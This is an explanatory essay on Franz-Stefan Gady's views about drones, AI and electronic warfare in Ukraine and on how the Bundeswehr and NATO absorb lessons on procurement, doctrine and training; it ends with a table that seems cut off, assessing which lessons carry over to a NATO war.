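# Franz-Stefan Gady on European Armies, New Technology and the Lessons of Ukraine

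## Who Gady is and what European armies are trying to learn from Ukraine

Franz-Stefan Gady is an Austrian military analyst, author and consultant who studies how armies fight and how they could reorganise to fight better. Much of his recent work concerns Russia's war against Ukraine, now in its fifth year, and what it means for European armies that have not fought an enemy of equal strength in decades. Both sides in Ukraine use millions of small drones, and software that helps find targets and, in a few cases, hit them. European governments want to know how much of this they should copy. Gady's account is useful because he has followed Ukrainian units in the field, but he also advises European armed forces and so has a professional stake in the question.

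The Diplomat's author page *Franz-Stefan Gady* lists him as a former senior editor and a columnist of that magazine who has reported from Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan, and as a research fellow on future conflict at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. In April 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, made him an adjunct senior fellow in its defence programme. Its announcement (CNAS, 2023) also mentions earlier posts at the EastWest Institute and the National Defense University, and work advising European and American forces on how to reorganise and what high-intensity wars will look like. He is a reserve officer and newspaper columnist in Austria.

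Gady also advises armies commercially. European Forum Alpbach's 2024 speaker page, *Franz-Stefan Gady*, lists founder and chief executive of Gady Consulting as his first role. Consultants on military reform benefit when armies believe they need reforming. The Deutscher Sachbuchpreis page for *Die Rückkehr des Krieges* attributes his repeated visits to Ukraine, Afghanistan and Iraq to both his consulting and his research. None of this shows that a client has ever influenced his conclusions, but the prize's biography describes his clients only as governments and armed forces in Europe and the United States, so readers cannot tell from it whether a given recommendation concerns a paying client.

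Gady sets out his views at length in two books. *Die Rückkehr des Krieges* ("The Return of War") appeared in November 2024, and jpc lists an updated paperback dated 30 March 2026. In the book, Gady argues that states once again treat war as a legitimate tool of politics, that people remain central to it whatever the technology, and that Europe needs a culture of deterrence to prevent war. *How the United States Would Fight China* followed in September 2025. According to Hurst's summary, Gady argues that American plans for a war over Taiwan rely on quick information superiority and a decisive victory, will probably fail, and would leave the United States in a long war of attrition for which it has not prepared.

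Attrition means wearing down the enemy's people and equipment. Military writers contrast it with manoeuvre, which means moving to disrupt the enemy's ability to fight as a whole, for example by breaking through a line and cutting off the units behind it. Most wars involve both. Manoeuvre on land has usually depended on combined arms warfare, in which infantry, armour, artillery, engineers, air defence and now drones fight together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Infantry protect tanks from attack at close range, for example, and engineers clear minefields so that infantry can advance. European armies mainly want to learn from Ukraine whether cheap drones have made combined arms warfare unworkable or have just become another part of it.

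### What a visit to the front can show

Gady studies war by repeatedly observing it first-hand. He has embedded with the Ukrainian armed forces, living and moving with units as their guest, as he did earlier with the Afghan army, NATO troops and Kurdish militias. In the introduction to *The Return of War* (Gady 2024), he grabs a helmet and runs for a bunker as explosions sound in the distance. Berni, who reviewed *Die Rückkehr des Krieges* for the Swiss military academy, writes that this experience separates Gady from the armchair general whom Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century theorist of war, mocked.

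The case for going is that much of what matters in a war never appears in the strike videos that both armies publish. For example, the videos don't show how many people a drone attack requires. A Ukrainian drone maker whom Oleksandra Molloy interviewed for *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, said that one attack on a trench involved a driver, an antenna technician, a pilot, someone to prepare the warheads and a commander, plus separate teams to scout and to relay the radio signal. A visitor who spent a few days with such a crew would almost certainly notice all these roles. An army that bought the drones and trained only pilots would lack most of the capability.

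Visits also give an incomplete picture. An army at war decides where its guests may go, and it has good reason to show them brigades that fight well and talk well. Gady's embeds in Ukraine have been on only one side of the front. Findings can date quickly too, since an officer in Molloy's study measured the speed of change in weeks. Molloy gives the typical range of fibre-optic drones as 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, but by the middle of the year there were reports of 40 to 50. An account published in June from a January visit could have understated the range by half. Gady's repeated visits help with this last problem, but they help less with the choice of units.

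Molloy's study is a reasonable cross-check because it uses a different method. It draws on 38 anonymous interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and with Australian officials and specialists, and covers developments up to June 2026. Interviews can cover more units than one traveller can visit, but they depend on what people choose to say, and manufacturers have an interest in promoting their products. Molloy also warns that footage and satellite images make the war look more transparent than it is, since both armies work hard to deceive and much of the operational picture stays hidden. The same caution applies to what visitors see in command posts.

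### Millions of drones and a deep zone of danger

The typical weapon of this war is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through its onboard camera, often straight into the target. According to Molloy, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. (Molloy calls this a 900 per cent rise, but it is a 900-fold rise.) Ukrainian forces used roughly 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Molloy's forecasts for 2026 are less reliable, because the same sentence says that output could double and that it could reach 20 million, which is more than four times the 2025 figure.

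Molloy's study gives contradictory accounts of how many casualties these drones cause. The introduction attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties to them, along with 60 to 70 per cent of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment, but Molloy later writes that artillery still causes most casualties. The contradiction may arise partly because drones and artillery work together. A drone hovers over a position, reports where the first shell fell and corrects the next one, so either the drone or the gun could be credited with the hit. The safe reading is that drones now find most targets and hit a very large share of them.

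FPV drones are one of several types in use. Loitering munitions, such as Russia's Lancet, circle over an area until they find or receive a target and then dive on it. They fly further than a typical FPV drone and carry a bigger warhead, and Russia has used them mainly to hunt Ukrainian artillery. Heavier drones with several rotors drop bombs, lay mines and bring supplies at night. Interceptor drones, which cost 1,000 to 5,000 dollars each, ram or shoot down other drones, including the long-range Shaheds that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. A Shahed costs around 35,000 dollars.

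All this has created a deep belt in which movement is deadly. Molloy puts the most lethal part at 5 to 15 kilometres behind the front line, with strikes reaching as far as 30 to 40. The danger is greatest there because soldiers in forward positions are mostly under cover and hard to see, whereas the people and vehicles that supply or relieve them have to cross open ground. One of Molloy's interviewees recalled that Ukrainian infantry used to spend about a week at the front before rotating out. As the route became more dangerous and replacements ran short, the stays grew longer, and some soldiers now remain in position for 90 to 120 days.

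Both armies have adapted by using smaller groups that are harder to see. Assaults that once involved a battalion with armour now often consist of three to ten people who infiltrate on foot or by motorcycle, preferably at night. Remote-controlled ground vehicles carry supplies, and in 2025 they delivered roughly 90 per cent of supplies on some stretches of the front, such as around Pokrovsk. Fog can open gaps in the belt. In November 2025 a Russian column advanced on Pokrovsk under several days of dense fog, which blinded the drones that would normally have destroyed it.

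### Jamming and the ways around it

Most small drones depend on a vulnerable radio link to the pilot. Electronic warfare means jamming, deceiving or locating the enemy's radio, navigation and sensor signals. A jammer blocks the pilot's commands or the video feed with noise, while spoofing feeds a receiver false coordinates so that it miscalculates its position. Drone makers respond by changing frequency, and jammer makers follow. In 2023 Ukrainian FPV drones used two main bands, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were spread between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, and no army has enough jammers to cover that range along an entire front. Jammers also need more power than before. A 20-watt module could protect a position in 2022 or 2023, but by 2026 anything under about 50 watts per channel was often not worth installing.

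In March 2024 a Ukrainian radio specialist, Serhiy Beskrestnov, documented Russian drones that could not be jammed because they received their commands through a hair-thin optical fibre that unrolled behind them. Ukrainian units copied the idea within about a week, and soldiers on both sides began carrying shotguns, since the only remaining defence is to hit the drone. The heavy spool leaves less room for explosives, however, and the fibre catches on trees, so pilots have to fly slowly in woodland.

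Because of fibre-optic drones, a good jammer no longer guarantees that a position is safe, but electronic warfare still matters. Radio-controlled drones remain in wide use, and Molloy still counts jamming as the most effective way to stop a drone in flight. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study that the French institute Ifri published with support from NATO's Allied Command Transformation, therefore goes too far in claiming that the fibre-optic drone made the electronic warfare race "obsolete". The study's own chapter on electronic warfare describes a continuous contest that now reaches down to small units.

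### What AI does at the front

The other way around jamming is to let the drone finish its attack autonomously. An autonomous machine can carry out part of a task, such as navigating or tracking a target, without a human steering it. Autonomy comes in degrees and is easily confused with having no crew. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Human operators controlled the machines from a distance, so the attack involved little or no autonomy.

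The best-known use of AI is guiding a drone in the last seconds of flight. The pilot flies the drone towards a target by radio and marks the target on the screen. Image-recognition software then follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it, so the drone no longer needs the radio link by the time a jammer next to the target cuts it. A related technique replaces satellite navigation on the way to the target. It compares the view from a downward-facing camera with stored images to work out where the drone is. The Ukrainian manufacturer who explained these methods to Molloy said that a simpler version of the first, which relies on motion sensors, works only if the target stays still.

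Ukraine and Russia had fielded only a small number of drones that can recognise a target and home in on it unaided, and Molloy judges AI guidance in the final phase still "immature and unreliable at scale" in mid-2026. A Ukrainian soldier in the study said that the makers of interceptors are all working towards full autonomy but have not reached it. Kostiuk and colleagues at one point call AI the "strategic game-changer" of 2025, but they find it performing narrow functions such as target tracking and route correction, while human operators keep control of lethal decisions. They consider small teams of people and machines more practical for now than autonomous swarms.

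Behind the front, AI is mostly used to sort images. Drones, satellites and other sensors deliver far more of them than any staff can watch, so software picks out likely vehicles and gun positions to give officers a shortlist. The results feed into command programs such as Delta and Kropyva, which show users friendly units, reported targets and available weapons. Much of this is ordinary mapping and networking with some AI added, but it may matter more than the guided drones because it shortens the time between seeing a target and firing at it. Molloy writes that with live drone video feeding into command posts and programs such as Delta, units can strike a fleeting target within minutes instead of hours. Kostiuk and colleagues rank software integration above the performance of any weapon as a source of speed in combat.

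European armies started far behind in drone warfare. Before 2022 they used drones mainly for reconnaissance and bought small numbers that they expected to keep for years. Armed drones were rarer still. Britain and France flew small fleets of American Reapers, and Germany's parliament did not approve weapons for its leased Heron TP drones until April 2022. Four years later, Ukrainians are teaching other European armies. At Aurora 26, a Swedish exercise with more than 18,000 soldiers from 13 countries, Ukrainian drone operators shared their experience and played the enemy, according to a picture caption in Midttun (2026), *Europe and Ukraine already have the force to stop Russia*.

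Copying the Ukrainians outright would still be risky. They turned to FPV drones partly because they were short of artillery shells, and neither side's aircraft can fly freely over the front. Nobody yet knows how much drones would dominate a war fought by an army with plenty of ammunition and a strong air force.

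## What Gady thinks AI and drones can and cannot do

Gady agrees that drones have changed how both sides fight in Ukraine, as the title of his article *How an Army of Drones Changed the Battlefield in Ukraine* (2023) shows, but he distrusts the hope that politicians and generals place in new technology. When he explains why Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive stalled, he begins with Russia's layered defences, its willingness to take heavy losses and its fierce local counterattacks. He also lists late Western deliveries and Ukrainian attacks that were at first poorly executed and lacking in coordination, which more drones would not have provided.

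### The promise of a quick, bloodless war

Gady makes his general argument about technology in the second chapter of *Die Rückkehr des Krieges*, "Technologische Fehleinschätzungen" ("Technological misjudgements"). His summary of the chapter names two mistaken beliefs. The first is that new technology lets Western states end the wars they start faster and with less bloodshed. Gady thinks this illusion of almost "surgical" precision tempts leaders into military adventures. The second is that technology makes wars less likely to take anyone by surprise.

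The publisher's sample includes that summary and the chapter's headings but not the chapter itself, so Gady's conclusions are clearer than his evidence for them. The headings cover, in order, wonder weapons and the "cult of technology", AI in warfare, Gaza, complexity, two kinds of logic, and AI in nuclear and information war. Complexity gets about eight pages, AI in warfare seven and Gaza six.

Gady dislikes descriptions of war as surgical, partly because of the time he has spent in war zones. He writes in his introduction that whenever he analyses a new weapon, he must remember that its purpose is to kill or wound young, healthy people. AI-guided weapons can also miss. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone steered by AI without a pilot headed for propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia,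 hit a wall and killed three civilians. The system was experimental, and one miss is little evidence of how accurate such drones are on average.

Gaza fits both errors Gady describes. On 7 October 2023 Hamas broke through a border fence that Israel had equipped with cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns, and the war that followed was neither short nor bloodless. Gady doesn't mention Gaza in his summary, however, so this may not be how he argues the point.

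His first chapter has another good example of surprise, although he uses it to make a different point. In January 2022 Western governments could see Russian troops massing near Ukraine. Olaf Scholz, then German chancellor, warned Moscow of serious economic consequences. Many Austrian and German business people whom Gady met that month felt safe because Russia earned so much from selling oil and gas to Europe. Gady thinks they overlooked Putin's personal ambition and his imperial view of history. Satellite images could show how many tanks were there, but not whether Putin meant to use them. American and British intelligence still warned of an invasion, so the technology was useful to people who were willing to believe that Russia would attack.

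Gady also thinks war is too complex to predict in peacetime. He compares an army that has not fought for decades to a football team that critics have watched only at training camp. Exercises and data analysis help, but nobody can measure in advance how hard the enemy will resist or how soldiers will behave under fire. Several Ukrainian soldiers told him that many foreign volunteers ran away in March 2022 when the first Russian shell exploded. An AI model trained on exercises would also lack data on enemy resistance and on soldiers' behavior under fire.

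Little beyond the headings is available on nuclear and information war. Gady calls AI a danger in both and gives each four or five pages. He says in the introduction that the book covers nuclear war only briefly. Both topics fit his wider claim that misjudgements start wars, but he mentions neither in his summary.

### Speed depends on the network

The IISS, where Gady has been a research fellow, published an essay with a similar warning in May 2020. Keller (2020) summarises the essay in *Artificial intelligence (AI) may fall short when applied to maneuver warfare* and credits it to the institute without naming an author, so it is safer to treat it as the institute's view than as an early statement of Gady's.

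The essay starts from the idea that manoeuvre now depends on making faster and better decisions than the enemy. AI could help, but only if an army knows more than its opponent and keeps control of its computer networks. An enemy who gets into the network can slow decisions down, or corrupt the data behind them so that the army makes mistakes faster. The essay also expresses doubt that speed would be decisive. Planners who hope to use AI to repeat the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led ground offensive lasted about 100 hours, may instead get a more technologically advanced war of attrition.

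That forecast describes the war in Ukraine rather well, though cheap drones with human pilots have slowed movement there far more than AI has. The forecast also resembles what Gady, in his 2025 book, expects of a war over Taiwan.

The point about networks still holds for the most capable AI. According to *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a study by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the most sophisticated models will probably need computing power outside the drone, and therefore a link that the enemy can jam. A smaller model can run on the drone itself, where jamming cannot cut it off, but it can do less. It can follow a marked target for the last few seconds of flight, but may not be able to run a large autonomous operation.

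Germany's army chief, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, is counting on such networks. He told *The Economist* in June 2026 that people are too slow to process all the information from a modern battlefield, and that the army needs a "digital backbone" and AI to do it, according to *Načelnik njemačke vojske* (2026), a report of the interview by the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna. Freuding also insists that a human will make the final decision on using force. He and Gady could agree on this if the AI only sorts reports, but they might disagree if it also interprets them.

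### Induction, abduction and the decoy column

Gady devotes about one page to "inductive versus abductive logic". Induction generalises from many past cases. Abduction starts from something puzzling and infers the best explanation from incomplete evidence, as a detective does, or a mechanic who hears a strange noise in an engine.

Hunter and Bowen centred an article, *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), on this distinction about a year before Gady's book came out. It is not clear whether Gady drew on it. They argue that war demands abductive decisions, that machine learning relies on induction, and that neither can replace the other. If they are right, more data and computing power will not make AI a good commander, either in a single battle or in strategy.

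In a hypothetical case, an army trains a sensor system on thousands of recordings of armoured columns, and the system learns their heat, spacing and radio traffic. In its records, 95 of every 100 signatures of a certain kind came from real tanks, so when it detects such a signature, it reports an armoured battalion with 95 per cent confidence. But the enemy has sent out one real column and four convincing decoys, made of inflatable tanks with heaters inside and recorded radio chatter. The system cannot tell the five apart, so the chance that it has detected the real column is one in five.

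More recordings of past columns would not help, because the enemy has since changed the odds that a column is a decoy. Decoy builders try to match the features the system has learned, so better decoys raise the system's confidence that they are real.

The commander has to ask why the column is there. It is moving in daylight under a clear sky, although the enemy knows that drones are watching. It is heading for a river without fuel trucks or bridging equipment. An attack may be coming and the engineers may be late, or the enemy may want the commander to move the reserves or to open fire and reveal where the artillery is. A drone flying low over the verge could help show which explanation is right before anyone fires, because real tanks leave deep ruts in soft ground and inflatable ones don't.

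According to *The Artificial Intelligence Battlespace*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, if armies fill the battlefield with systems designed to fool machines, people will have to check the machines continually, and much of the promised speed will disappear.

### Can a machine ask why?

Medical diagnosis is a good test of the claim that machines cannot reason abductively. A doctor begins with a few symptoms, thinks of illnesses that could cause them and orders the test that best tells them apart. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in this way, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per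 cent of the time, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

The claim no longer holds as a general rule. Hunter and Bowen could reply that the system is still inductive because it learned from an enormous number of past texts. But if such a system finds explanations better than trained people do, calling it inductive doesn't help a commander predict what it will be unable to do. Gady made his version of the claim in 2024, when the evidence against it was much weaker.

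The result does not show whether AI could recognize a decoy column. Patients sometimes lie, but the symptoms of a disease are not designed to mislead the doctor, as a decoy is designed to mislead a commander. In the simulated cases, the tests that the system ordered produced results, but the enemy may shoot down the drone that a commander sends to look for ruts. Published medical cases also include a confirmed diagnosis, while a commander may never find out whether a column was a feint, so neither the commander nor the software can learn much from the episode.

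Lindsay (2023) explains the difficulty better in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Lindsay argues that commercial AI succeeds because the institutions around it suit it, and that war may not provide such conditions. Medicine provides them to an unusual degree, with agreed names for diseases, standard tests and shared records. The medical result does not contradict this argument, which concerns the setting in which a machine works and does not assume a fixed limit to what machines can infer.

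There is less evidence on military planning itself. Military Strategy Magazine reports experiments at the US Army War College in which language models could not calculate reliably or truly reason about geography, and lacked dependable long-term memory. Models have improved quickly at calculation, so that finding is probably out of date. Weak geographical reasoning would matter more to a commander trying to work out why a column is on a particular road.

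People also misjudge situations, so they are not a reliable standard for judging AI. In 1944 the Allies used dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main invasion would come at Calais. Gady's first chapter describes many leaders who chose the wrong explanation. The most useful experiment would compare officers using AI with officers working without it, against an opponent free to deceive both groups.

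Until someone runs it, the design of the software matters a great deal. The foreword to *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), a US Army War College study, argues that armies will gain an advantage from systems that expose uncertainty and encourage critical questions, not from replacing judgement with faster computation. (AI helped to write the foreword, according to a note.) For the commander at the river, software that listed three explanations and the evidence missing for each would be more useful than software that only reported 95 per cent confidence.

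### Do tanks still matter?

The most forceful challenge to caution about drones comes from the Ukrainians who fly them. *From tanks to drones*, by Urbancik and Müller, reports on a briefing that members of Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment gave journalists in Berlin in May 2026. Corporal Dmytro Zhluktenko, who analyses combat lessons for the regiment, said he had seen one tank on the battlefield in the past year, yet German officers still call tanks the most important thing in war. Captain Oleksandr Voitko, a deputy commander, attributed 80 per cent of Russian infantry losses to FPV drones and drones that drop bombs, and said that the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, lacked both. He mocked the idea of buying drones at the last moment, since nobody knows when that moment will be.

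Other evidence strengthens their case. According to an article carried by CNAS (2025), Ukrainian drones account for 90 per cent of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles, although such counts are uncertain when drones and artillery work together. Drones are also far cheaper than their targets. Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO Part Three* puts the cost of a drone at hundreds of dollars and that of Russian armour at tens of thousands, though the armour figure is far too low for a tank. Even if only one 500-dollar drone in fifty destroyed its target, each kill would cost 25,000 dollars in drones, while a modern tank costs several million.

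Germany plans to give its brigade in Lithuania 123 Leopard 2A8 tanks by 2027, along with several thousand attack drones. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank. One brigade would need only a small share of that, but several thousand drones might still last only weeks in heavy fighting. According to the same essay, combat has ended the massed use of armour.

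Charles Oliviero and Phil Halton, two retired Canadian officers, reply in the Modern War Institute's *The Menace of Misunderstanding* that drones can deny ground to an enemy but cannot seize or hold it, which still takes infantry, armour, engineers and artillery. They compare drones to the machine gun, which stopped movement in the First World War. Armies moved again once they learned to use tanks, aircraft, artillery and infantry together, and by 1945 automatic weapons were everywhere without causing a stalemate. Anti-tank missiles and attack helicopters later led to similar predictions of the tank's end.

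Both sides have a stake in the argument. The Ukrainian officers were offering to train German troops, while Oliviero and Halton have written a book defending the tank, and Oliviero once commanded a tank regiment. The history they cite also supports their opponents' case more than they admit. The machine gun did not end infantry, but it helped to end the cavalry charge, and armies needed a new machine to restore movement. The tank could become obsolete as the cavalry horse did.

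They also discuss Hedgehog 2025, an exercise in Estonia in which about ten Ukrainian drone operators reportedly "destroyed" nearly 20 armoured vehicles in a day. They blame the losses on poor tactics, such as moving in dense columns with little concealment. That may be right, but they concede that no official account of the results is public.

The best evidence for combined arms comes from Ukraine. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an analyst attributes recent Ukrainian improvements partly to better use of drones, but much more to better integration of drones, infantry and artillery. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, based on a separate study, reports that Ukrainian forces have begun to develop new ways of manoeuvring with combined arms. Capaul (2025), in *Drohnenkriegsführung im Ukrainekrieg*, a study in the Swiss army's journal,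 also attributes much of the drones' effect to coordinated use, but adds that drones have in practice become a separate branch of the force. An army that accepts this has to train and supply drone units on a large scale, which is much of what Voitko asks for.

Gady sides with the advocates of combined arms. According to Berni, he rejects technological determinism (the idea that technology alone decides how armies fight) and favours a broad mix of weapons that complement one another. In the book he places technology last among seven influences on warfare, after culture, doctrine, force structure, geography, the domains in which forces fight, and resources. Berni does not report how many tanks Gady thinks an army should keep.

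The disagreement is about whether armour can cross the belt of ground that drones watch. Zhluktenko's single tank shows how rarely crews now try, but crews with better protection against drones might still succeed. Even the Hoover Institution essay describes armour's original purpose as getting soldiers across ground swept by fire, and Ukrainian infantry still have to cross such ground. Freuding wants the tank to become a "mothership" that directs ground robots and drones while keeping its gun for close combat. The Bundeswehr has not yet tested that idea against an enemy with as many drones as Russia.

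## How lessons reach the Bundeswehr and NATO, and where they get stuck

In June 2025 Gady gave the German newspaper WELT an interview about why Europe's armed forces and arms industry struggle to learn systematically from the war. Many individual officers have learned from it, but an army has learned a lesson only when units whose officers never went to Ukraine also act differently, and that takes much longer.

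A lesson passes through six stages. Somebody observes it, and the army judges whether it applies at home. Doctrine writers turn it into instructions for fighting, and the procurement office buys what those instructions require. Soldiers train with the equipment, then test in a large exercise whether they can use it against an opponent. Gady's interview concerns the whole process, but the detailed evidence on where lessons get stuck comes mainly from other analysts and German officers, who don't necessarily share his views.

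### One lesson, six stages

The fibre-optic drone is a good lesson to follow because it has a clear starting date, March 2024, when Beskrestnov documented the Russian version. For an army at peace, the main lesson is defensive. Jammers are no longer enough, so every unit also needs a way to hit drones.

Observation was easy here because the news was public almost at once, but somebody still has to write the lesson down and assign a colleague to act on it. Sweijs, Feldhusen and colleagues (2026) write in *Lessons That Transfer*, a Hague Centre for Strategic Studies study for the Dutch army, that European forces identify few lessons from the war and implement even fewer. Other lessons are harder to observe. Gady discussed the difficulty of judging progress in a June 2026 podcast, according to CNAS's *Franz-Stefan Gady on Why It's So Hard to Judge Progress* (2026). If specialists cannot tell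 which side is gaining, they will also struggle to tell which methods are working.

The army then has to judge whether the lesson applies to its own units, for example the German brigade in Lithuania. About a third of Lithuania is forest, where the fibre catches on trees, so one officer could reasonably consider the threat smaller there. Another could answer that supply trucks use roads, where the fibre runs freely. An army can also misidentify the cause of a failure. If it concluded from Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive only that it needed more drones, it would miss the poor coordination that Gady partly blames.

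Doctrine has to specify who watches the sky, who shoots, how far apart vehicles drive and when a unit switches off its radios. Gady lists culture and doctrine ahead of technology among the influences on warfare, so he would probably expect little from new equipment without such rules. Germany's military strategy of April 2026 is much less specific than the guidance a platoon leader needs on seeing a drone trailing a fibre-optic cable. *Reading Germany's Rearmament* (2026), published by the American foreign policy institute FPRI, describes the strategy as combining NATO's capability targets with national ones and adding plans for personnel, reserves and modernisation.

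An army can buy simple equipment such as shotguns quickly, but interceptor drones and radar-guided guns take longer. An April commentary in Euronews (2026) blames a procurement culture that prefers familiar products, long planning cycles and large contractors. It also criticises the head of Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, for mocking Ukraine's 3D-printed drones. High manufacturing standards make much more sense for a vehicle that has to last thirty years than for a drone that flies once.

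Training has improved. Euronews (2026) reported in May that Ukrainian soldiers teach at German army schools, including in Munster and Ingolstadt, under an agreement from February 2026. They cover tactics, drone defence and lessons from the front. Freuding, the army chief, said in April that using drones had to become "second nature". The two governments published few other details, so it is hard to say how many German soldiers the instructors reach.

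The last stage is an exercise in which the opponent is free to win. Sweijs and colleagues write that at Hedgehog 2025 in Estonia, Ukrainian drone specialists eliminated two battalions in one day. Their source is the article by Oliviero and Halton, so this is not independent confirmation. An exercise has the same limits as the football training camp in Gady's comparison, but it can show mistakes such as soldiers parking their vehicles too close together.

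### Slow buying and slow habits

Hedgehog also helps to separate procurement problems from cultural ones. The reported faults included dense columns of vehicles and poor concealment. Faster procurement would not have corrected these, because units can spread out, hide and keep their radios quiet without buying anything. If the same units had dispersed well but had no interceptors, the procurement system would deserve more of the blame.

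*Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* ("More AI for defence and resilience"), a 2026 paper by Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, also treats the two as separate tasks, calling for a profound change of mindset in the Bundeswehr and the defence ministry and for changes to planning and procurement. But each problem can worsen the other. If an official risks an investigation for buying a drone that turns out to be obsolete but faces no penalty for buying a good one late, caution is a sensible response to the rules, and speeches about innovation will not change it.

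Ukraine rewards speed directly through its Army of Drones Bonus programme, which gives units points for verified strikes that they can exchange for better equipment. Brigades also compete for recruits. Sweijs and colleagues credit this competition with much of Ukraine's rapid innovation, but they also report that successful brigades attract the best people and equipment while weak ones lose soldiers to desertion. Within a single corps, some formations had casualty rates of 5 to 10 per cent and others had rates of 50 per cent. Ukraine has more than 130 brigades and can tolerate some weak ones, but most European armies have only a handful.

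### Four to eight generations

Even an army willing to adopt new drones has trouble buying them quickly enough. If drones change substantially every six months, a purchase that takes two years spans four generations, or eight if they change every three months. A drone that could withstand the enemy's jamming when the army wrote its requirements may be useless by the time it arrives.

Suppose an army orders 12,000 drones and receives 500 a month for two years, while a new generation appears every three to six months. If the contract fixes the design at the start, the last delivery is four to eight generations old. If the manufacturer may update the design with each generation, the last delivery is current, but most of the stored drones are not. Only 3,000 are current with six-month generations, and 1,500 with three-month generations.

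An army at peace therefore needs enough drones to train with, plus a reserve to fight with until the factories catch up. The size of the reserve depends on how quickly production can grow. Suppose the army would use 500 drones a day in a war and that factory output would rise evenly from zero to that level. If this took 180 days, the army would need a reserve of 45,000 drones (half of 500 × 180). If it took 60 days, 15,000 would be enough. At 500 dollars each, the extra 30,000 drones would cost 15 million dollars, a small sum by the standards of defence budgets. The greater danger is that the stored drones would no longer work against the enemy's defences.

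A drone's airframe and motors may stay useful for years, while its radio and guidance software fall behind within months. An army could store the slow-ageing parts and add the rest shortly before use. Software updates also help, for example by enabling a drone to recognise a new vehicle. But they cannot make a radio transmit on frequencies its hardware doesn't support or convert a radio-controlled drone to fibre-optic control, so replaceable radio modules matter as much as the right to update the code.

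The contract has to allow for all this. The army could pay for a monthly production capacity and a level of performance, such as hitting a moving vehicle despite jamming, instead of ordering a fixed model. It could test each batch against the latest jammers and let the manufacturer change the design without a new tender. The army would also want permission to alter the software on its own, since every update would otherwise require another negotiation. The drawbacks are that the state pays for factory capacity that may stand idle, and parliament approves spending without knowing exactly which drone the money will buy.

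Most equipment doesn't need these terms. An artillery shell that arrives two years after the order is still a good shell.

### What Germany had changed by late 2026

Gady gave his interview before the training agreement with Ukraine and the new military strategy, so his remarks are not a judgement of either. Germany has also opened an innovation centre at Erding in Bavaria, begun to reform BAAINBw (the federal office that buys and maintains the Bundeswehr's equipment), planned a much larger drone fleet and started trials of AI-supported strike networks.

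The Erding centre is most useful after the Bundeswehr has assessed a lesson and before it buys equipment. Soldiers and engineers there could fly a fibre-optic drone through German woodland and find out within days how often the fibre snags, before anyone writes a long list of requirements. But a good test result does not oblige the army to rewrite its manuals or BAAINBw to order the equipment.

The BAAINBw reform addresses purchasing. In July 2026 critics were still warning that slow procurement could derail the Bundeswehr's modernisation, according to DW's *Is Germany investing in the right weapons?* (2026). Equipment ordered under the old procedures keeps arriving for years, so such complaints would continue even if the reform were working. It would be fairer to judge the reform by how many months pass between a unit's request and its first usable delivery, and by whether the design can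 change during that time.

A larger drone fleet addresses the need to buy drones and, if commanders let soldiers crash them, the need to train with them. The total number is a poor measure of success, because 10,000 drones of one ageing model could be less useful than 2,000 current ones with a factory ready to make more.

The strike networks connect drones and other sensors to software that proposes targets, and to weapons that can hit them. Trials mainly help with doctrine and exercises, since they force an army to decide who may approve a strike and how quickly. Full use is a long way off. In a June 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Roderich Kiesewetter, a Christian Democratic member of the German parliament, noted that the Bundeswehr is supposed to be able to defend Germany by 2029. Under the strategy, however, AI-supported situational awareness and long-range precision strike are not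 expected to be in place until 2035. If drones kept changing at their current rate, they would go through 18 to 36 generations between 2026 and 2035.

Most of these measures help with testing, buying and training. They do less for judgement and doctrine, where money is least able to correct mistakes. Germany has responded better to Gady's criticism about equipment than to his criticism about how an institution learns.

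### What carries over to a NATO war

An army that learns faster could also learn the wrong lessons faster. Sweijs and colleagues list several ways in which a war between Russia and NATO would differ from the one in Ukraine. The airspace would be more contested, working division and corps headquarters would coordinate NATO's brigades, and the risk of nuclear escalation would probably restrain both sides more. Russia's army would also have changed since 2022. The study builds on a visit to Ukraine in autumn 2025. They assess whether each lesson is new, would apply to a NATO war and matters to European land forces. They find that three of their four lessons would apply to such a war, and the fourth only in part.

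| Lesson from Ukraine | Does it carry over? | Reason | What European armies would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors make it very hard to move or gather forces unseen | Yes | Small drones are cheap and don't depend on air superiority; aircraft and satellites would add to them | Drones, interceptors and electronic warfare at brigade level and below; decoys; strict control of radio signals |
| Software combines reports and proposes targets | Yes | It doesn't depend on conditions peculiar to Ukraine | A European system that keeps working under attack and without a single American supplier |
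| Competition between units speeds up learning but widens gaps in quality | In part | European armies recruit centrally and cannot tolerate weak brigades | Rewards for good ideas and faster feedback, with common standards |
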